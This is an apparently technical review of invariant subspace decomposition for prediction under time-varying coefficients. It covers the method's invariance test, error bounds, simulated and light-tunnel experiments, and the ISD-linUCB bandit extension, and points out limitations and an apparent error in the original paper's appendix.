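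No one has proved how quickly the tilt shrinks. In their 2026 paper, Lazzaretto and colleagues assume that it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the history length, apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the tilt would then take four times as much history. Standard results give this rate for a single fixed covariance matrix but do not directly cover matrices that change over time, so they checked the assumption in simulations. They also compared their decision algorithm with a version that was given the true subspaces. The two performed more similarly as the history grew from 1,000 to 3,500 to 8,000 observations.

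More data do not correct a flaw in the invariance test itself. If the blocks are uncorrelated with each other, the covariance that the test looks for in block j is

(γⱼ(t) − b(j))ᵀ Σⱼ(t) b(j)

where γⱼ(t) contains the true coefficients in the block and Σⱼ(t) is its covariance matrix. This is one number per window, whatever the dimension of the block. In a block of three dimensions, the coefficients can therefore move in two directions without changing it.

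Suppose X1 and X3 are each correlated with X2, by amounts that vary over time, but not with each other. The three predictors then form one block. The coefficient of X1 is always 1, that of X2 is always 0, and that of X3 alternates between 1 and −1, so the average coefficients are (1, 0, 0). Predicting with these averages leaves an error consisting of X3 and noise, neither of which is correlated with X1. The block therefore passes the test in every window, although the coefficient of X3 keeps changing sign. The whole block then belongs to the estimated invariant subspace, so the second regression cannot recover the effect of X3. Cross-validation does little to prevent this, because any λ that admits a block with a larger chance correlation also admits this one.

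Lazzaretto and colleagues base the test on the condition that every time-invariant parameter lies in the invariant subspace. In the example, the vector (1, 0, 0) violates this condition. Where the condition is doubtful, they suggest checking the variance or the gradient of the projected coefficients across windows instead. The coefficient of X3 has a variance of 1 across windows, which would be easy to detect.

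Real data can also contain correlations that hide an invariant direction. Lazzaretto and colleagues applied ISD to measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device in which a sensor receives light from a main source and two small LEDs. Rotating polarizers change the effect of the main source but not those of the LEDs, so they expected two invariant directions. From 7,000 observations, ISD found only one, mostly along the first LED. They attribute this to the main source's correlation of −0.107 with the second LED, compared with almost none with the first. The correlation is weak, but in a sample this large it is clearly not sampling noise.

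In her thesis, Lazzaretto notes that the theory does not depend on this estimation procedure. She proposes looking for more robust ways to recover the subspaces, or for a joint objective that learns the decomposition and the predictors together. A joint objective could also use the response in the search for blocks, which might settle ties such as the one in the earlier example with coefficients (1, t, 1).

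## How it compares with fixed and refitted predictors

Theorem 3 of Lazzaretto and colleagues shows what an analyst gains by estimating only the moving part from recent data. If the noise variance is σ² throughout, the excess error of ISD is at most

σ² × [C(inv) × dim(inv)/n + C(res) × dim(res)/m]

Here dim(inv) and dim(res) are the dimensions of the invariant and residual subspaces, and the constants C(inv) and C(res) depend on the distribution of the predictors. A method that uses only the m recent observations cannot guarantee an error below σ²p/m. ISD replaces p/m with dim(inv)/n + dim(res)/m. The proof relies on the two projections being uncorrelated, so the squared error of the whole prediction is the sum of the squared errors of its two parts.

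For the values in the simulations (σ² = 0.64, seven fixed dimensions and three moving ones) and the longest history, n = 6,000, the table gives the bounds with both constants set to 1. It also gives the errors for normally distributed predictors, using the exact OLS formula for three coefficients and for ten. (The ISD column for normal predictors leaves out the error in the fixed part, which is only about 0.001.)

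| Recent observations (m) | ISD bound | OLS bound | ISD, normal predictors | OLS, normal predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The gain in short windows is larger than the bounds indicate. ISD needs about 31 recent observations to match the error that OLS reaches with 100. It can also work with fewer than ten observations, which are too few for OLS to have a unique solution. With eight, its error would be 0.48.

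All these figures assume that the analyst knows the two subspaces. Theorem 3 has no term for tilted directions or wrongly labeled blocks. Its guaranteed gain over OLS is σ² × dim(inv) × (1/m − C(inv)/n), so n must also be large relative to m. With C(inv) = 1, a history ten times as long as the adaptation data gives nine-tenths of the largest possible gain. For m = 15, that is only 150 observations. The much longer histories in the simulations are needed to find the subspaces.

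### Simulated shifts without recent responses

For the zero-shot task, Lazzaretto and colleagues reused the simulated histories from their recovery experiment, where the three moving coefficients lie between −0.25 and 1. They set all three to −1 for a test period of 250 observations. They used R², the explained variance divided by the variance of the response, to compare β̂(inv) with the maximin effect and with OLS fitted to the whole history.

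β̂(inv) explained the least variance on the historical data. In the test period, its explained variance was positive once the history was long enough, while OLS and the maximin effect both had negative explained variance.

A simplified version shows how severe this shift is. Suppose all ten directions are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the moving coefficients averaged 0.5 in the history but are −1 in the test period. The seven fixed directions explain 7 × 0.2² = 0.28 of the variance. Each of the three moving directions adds 2 × 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5² = −1.25 to the pooled fit's explained variance in the test period, which brings the total to −3.47. Even a historical average of 0.05 would make the pooled fit worse than a constant.

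The result agrees with the worst-case guarantee of Theorem 2, but the test favors ISD. If the moving coefficients had stayed at 0.5, the pooled fit would have explained 1.03, while β(inv) would still have explained only 0.28. In this simplified version, β(inv) predicts better only when the moving coefficients fall below 0.25, half their historical average.

### Simulated shifts with recent responses

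For the adaptation task, the history had 6,000 observations. The moving coefficients then changed to −0.5 for 1,000 observations and to −2 for another 1,000. ISD and rolling OLS each used the last m observations to predict the next one. Lazzaretto and colleagues repeated the simulation 20 times for each window length.

ISD had the lower error at window lengths m = 15 and m = 20. The difference shrank as the window grew, and the two methods had comparable errors at m = 100. When ISD used the true decomposition instead of the estimated one, it had the lower error at every window length.

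Errors in the estimated subspaces can explain this difference. A longer window reduces noise, but the second regression works only within the estimated residual subspace, so it cannot correct a change that falls outside that subspace. In the simplified version, a change from 0.5 to −2 in three coefficients moves the coefficient vector by about 4.3. If the estimated invariant subspace is tilted 3 degrees toward that change, the extra error is (4.3 × sin 3°)², or about 0.05, which cancels the entire gain at m = 100. Canceling the larger gain at m = 15 would take a tilt of 16 degrees.

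In an appendix, Lazzaretto and colleagues plot these errors against the leading terms of the theorem, but the values on the two axes appear to be swapped. At m = 15, σ²dim(inv)/m is 0.30 and σ²dim(res)/m is 0.13, but the printed values are 0.13 and 0.30. Their statement that the gain over OLS exceeds σ²dim(inv)/m is correct either way, since the gain at m = 15 is about 1.4. They also state that the error of ISD with the true invariant component is below σ²dim(res)/m. This is false with the correct value, because the error is 0.17, which is below the printed 0.30 but above the correct 0.13. Their proof shows that the error cannot be smaller than σ²dim(res)/m. The theorem is unaffected, because C(res) can be greater than 1.

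In another simulation, the moving coefficients took the values −0.3, −0.65 and −1 for 150 observations each, and the window had 30 observations. Over the whole period, ISD explained more variance on average than rolling OLS, and than β̂(inv) or the maximin effect without adaptation.

### The light tunnel

The paper's only real data come from the light tunnel, which Juan Gamella and colleagues developed. The response is the sensor's infrared reading, and the three predictors are the intensities of the main source and the two LEDs. The effect of the main source is proportional to cos²(θ), where θ is the angle between the two polarizers. Lazzaretto and colleagues treated θ as unknown, so none of the methods had data on what changed the main source's coefficient.

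In the 7,000 historical observations, cos²(θ) varied widely between 0 and 1. In the 1,000 test observations it was only a few hundredths, so the polarizers blocked nearly all the light from the main source. The three fixed predictors had the following R²:

| Predictor | Historical data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| ISD, invariant component | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| OLS on the whole history | 0.558 | −10.703 |
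| Maximin effect | 0.477 | −2.194 |

An R² of −10.703 means that the variance of OLS's prediction error was 11.7 times that of the response. OLS had estimated the main source's average effect over many angles, but that effect almost disappeared in the test period. The maximin effect also failed, though by less. Its guarantee covers only coefficients like those in the historical data, and its estimate may give little weight to short periods when the main source had a weak effect.

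ISD was the only method to beat a constant prediction, but it explained only about 6% of the variance. Lazzaretto and colleagues expected a low R² because the main source is much stronger than the LEDs. ISD's R² was probably higher on the test data because the LEDs account for a larger share of the variation when the polarizers block the main source.

ISD found a single invariant direction, with weights of 0.14 on the main source, 0.96 on the first LED and 0.25 on the second. The second LED was weakly correlated with the main source in the historical data, so the two had to be in the same block. The effect of the second LED is constant, but the coefficient of the main source changes, so the whole block went into the residual subspace. The version of ISD that does not require orthogonal subspaces could in principle keep both dimensions if the slope relating the second LED to the main source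 stayed the same. The paper does not report a test of this.

For adaptation, the researchers used a rolling window of eight observations. ISD had the highest total explained variance over the test period, but was only slightly ahead of rolling OLS. Because only one dimension is fixed, ISD still has to estimate two of the three coefficients from recent data, so the leading term of the error falls only from 3σ²/8 to 2σ²/8. The experiment therefore supports the zero-shot claim more strongly than the adaptation claim, and Lazzaretto and colleagues call it a toy example.

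### Methods missing from the comparison

In the adaptation experiments, the only refitted competitor was rolling OLS, which discards all data from before the window. An analyst with a long history of data could also use methods such as smoothing and state-space filters, which Lazzaretto and colleagues mention in their introduction but do not test.

The simplest way to shrink the recent fit toward the historical one is to take a weighted average of the two coefficient vectors. If the recent fit has expected error V and the historical fit has error D at the current time, the best weights give an error of VD/(V + D). In the simplified version of the simulation with m = 15, V is 1.6. When three coefficients have moved from 0.5 to −0.5, D is 3, and the best average has an error of 1.04, compared with 0.17 for ISD with the correct subspaces.

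If each coefficient has moved by only 0.2, however, D is 0.12 and the error of the best average is 0.11. Shrinkage would then be better than ISD, and it doesn't require finding subspaces. The analyst wouldn't know D, but could choose the weights by cross-validation on the history. A ridge penalty on the distance from the historical coefficients would probably work better than a plain average in short windows, where OLS is very unstable.

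Discounting gives each observation less weight as it ages. State-space filters update the coefficients with each new response, using an assumed rate of drift. Both should do well when the coefficients drift slowly, but the simulations test abrupt changes. An analyst could also combine either method with ISD by applying it within the residual subspace, where there are fewer coefficients to track.

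### Choosing actions when rewards change

In March 2026, Lazzaretto and colleagues extended ISD to decision problems called contextual bandits, with an algorithm named ISD-linUCB. In each round, an agent sees some information (the context), chooses one of several actions and receives a reward, but does not find out what the other actions would have earned. For instance, the electricity supplier might choose each day among five messages asking customers to use less power in the evening. The weather forecast is the context, and the resulting saving is the reward.

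The expected reward is φ(X,a)ᵀγ(0,t), where φ(X,a) is a known vector of p features describing the context X and the action a. The regret over T rounds is the expected difference between the total reward of the best action in each round and the total reward of the actions the agent chose. To keep regret low, the agent must try uncertain actions often enough to learn about them, but not so often that it gives up much reward.

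LinUCB, a standard algorithm for this problem, does this by keeping a set of coefficient vectors plausible given the data so far. It chooses the action with the highest reward under any vector in the set, so it favors actions that are good or still uncertain. If the coefficients do not change, its regret is at most of order p√T, up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √p comes from the error in the estimated coefficients, and the other from the number of directions the agent has to explore.

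ISD-linUCB estimates the subspaces and the invariant component from T₀ earlier rounds. It then subtracts the invariant component's contribution from each new reward and explores only the residual subspace, allowing for the remaining uncertainty about the invariant component. If the agent knows the subspaces and the invariant component, the regret is of order p(res)√T rather than p√T, where p(res) is the residual dimension. With ten features and three residual dimensions, the leading term falls by 70%. Lazzaretto and colleagues also show that, even with that knowledge, no algorithm can in general improve on the order p(res)√T.

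These bounds apply only to a period in which the coefficients are constant, such as the weeks after a new tariff takes effect. For the harder problem of coefficients that keep changing during the T rounds, earlier algorithms use sliding windows, discounting or periodic restarts. Their regret is at most of order p^(7/8) T^(3/4) B^(1/4), where B is an upper bound on the total change in the coefficients. Lazzaretto and colleagues suggest using such methods within the residual subspace but do not prove a bound for the combination.

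### The cost of learning the subspaces

When the agent has to estimate the subspaces, a small tilt causes a loss in every round. This loss is of order 1/√T₀, so over T rounds it adds up to T/√T₀, which equals √T × √(T/T₀). The full regret bound is of order

√T × p(res) × [1 + √(T/(λ₀T₀)) × (√p(inv) + √max(λ₀, 1/λ₀))]

where p(inv) is the invariant dimension, and λ₀ measures how well the earlier actions explored the least explored direction. The second term in the square brackets becomes negligible if T₀ is much larger than T.

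Lazzaretto and colleagues simulated T = 500 rounds with seven fixed and three moving dimensions. With λ₀ = 1 and hidden constants and logarithms ignored, the factor multiplying √T in ISD-linUCB's regret bound is 10.7 for a history of T₀ = 1,000, 7.1 for T₀ = 3,500 and 5.7 for T₀ = 8,000. The factor for LinUCB is 10, so by this rough calculation the shortest history should give no advantage. In the simulations, however, ISD-linUCB had lower regret than LinUCB for all three histories, so the bound seems pessimistic.

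They also ran simulations using the true subspaces, with 2,000 earlier rounds and 100 new ones. With ten features, regret grew roughly in proportion to the residual dimension as they raised it from two to eight. When they kept the residual dimension at two and raised the number of features from three to ten, LinUCB's regret increased steadily, while ISD-linUCB's hardly changed.

The bound accounts for tilted subspaces but not for moving directions that the agent wrongly treats as fixed. Unless the agent re-estimates the invariant part, this error does not shrink as it collects rewards in the new period. Regret can then grow in proportion to T, faster than √T.

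The simulated histories were also unusually informative because the agent had chosen its earlier actions at random. A supplier's past choices would be less varied. If λ₀ were 0.1 instead of 1, the factor for T₀ = 8,000 would rise from 5.7 to about 17. Past choices can also create correlation between the two subspaces. When an agent picks actions for their total reward, it usually chooses an action with a weak fixed part only if the moving part is strong, so the two parts tend to be negatively correlated in the data. An invariant component estimated from such data could be biased. The simulations avoid this by using random actions and not updating the component later.

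Lazzaretto and colleagues compared ISD-linUCB with sliding-window and discounting algorithms, but only with constant coefficients during the new rounds. They set the window to the full T rounds and the discount factor to 0.999, and both algorithms performed about as well as LinUCB. This comparison shows the benefit of exploring fewer dimensions, but not how ISD-linUCB would perform against these algorithms if the rewards kept changing. For rewards that change too fast to track, Lazzaretto suggests choosing actions by the invariant component alone, which is safer but gives up any gain from the time-varying component.
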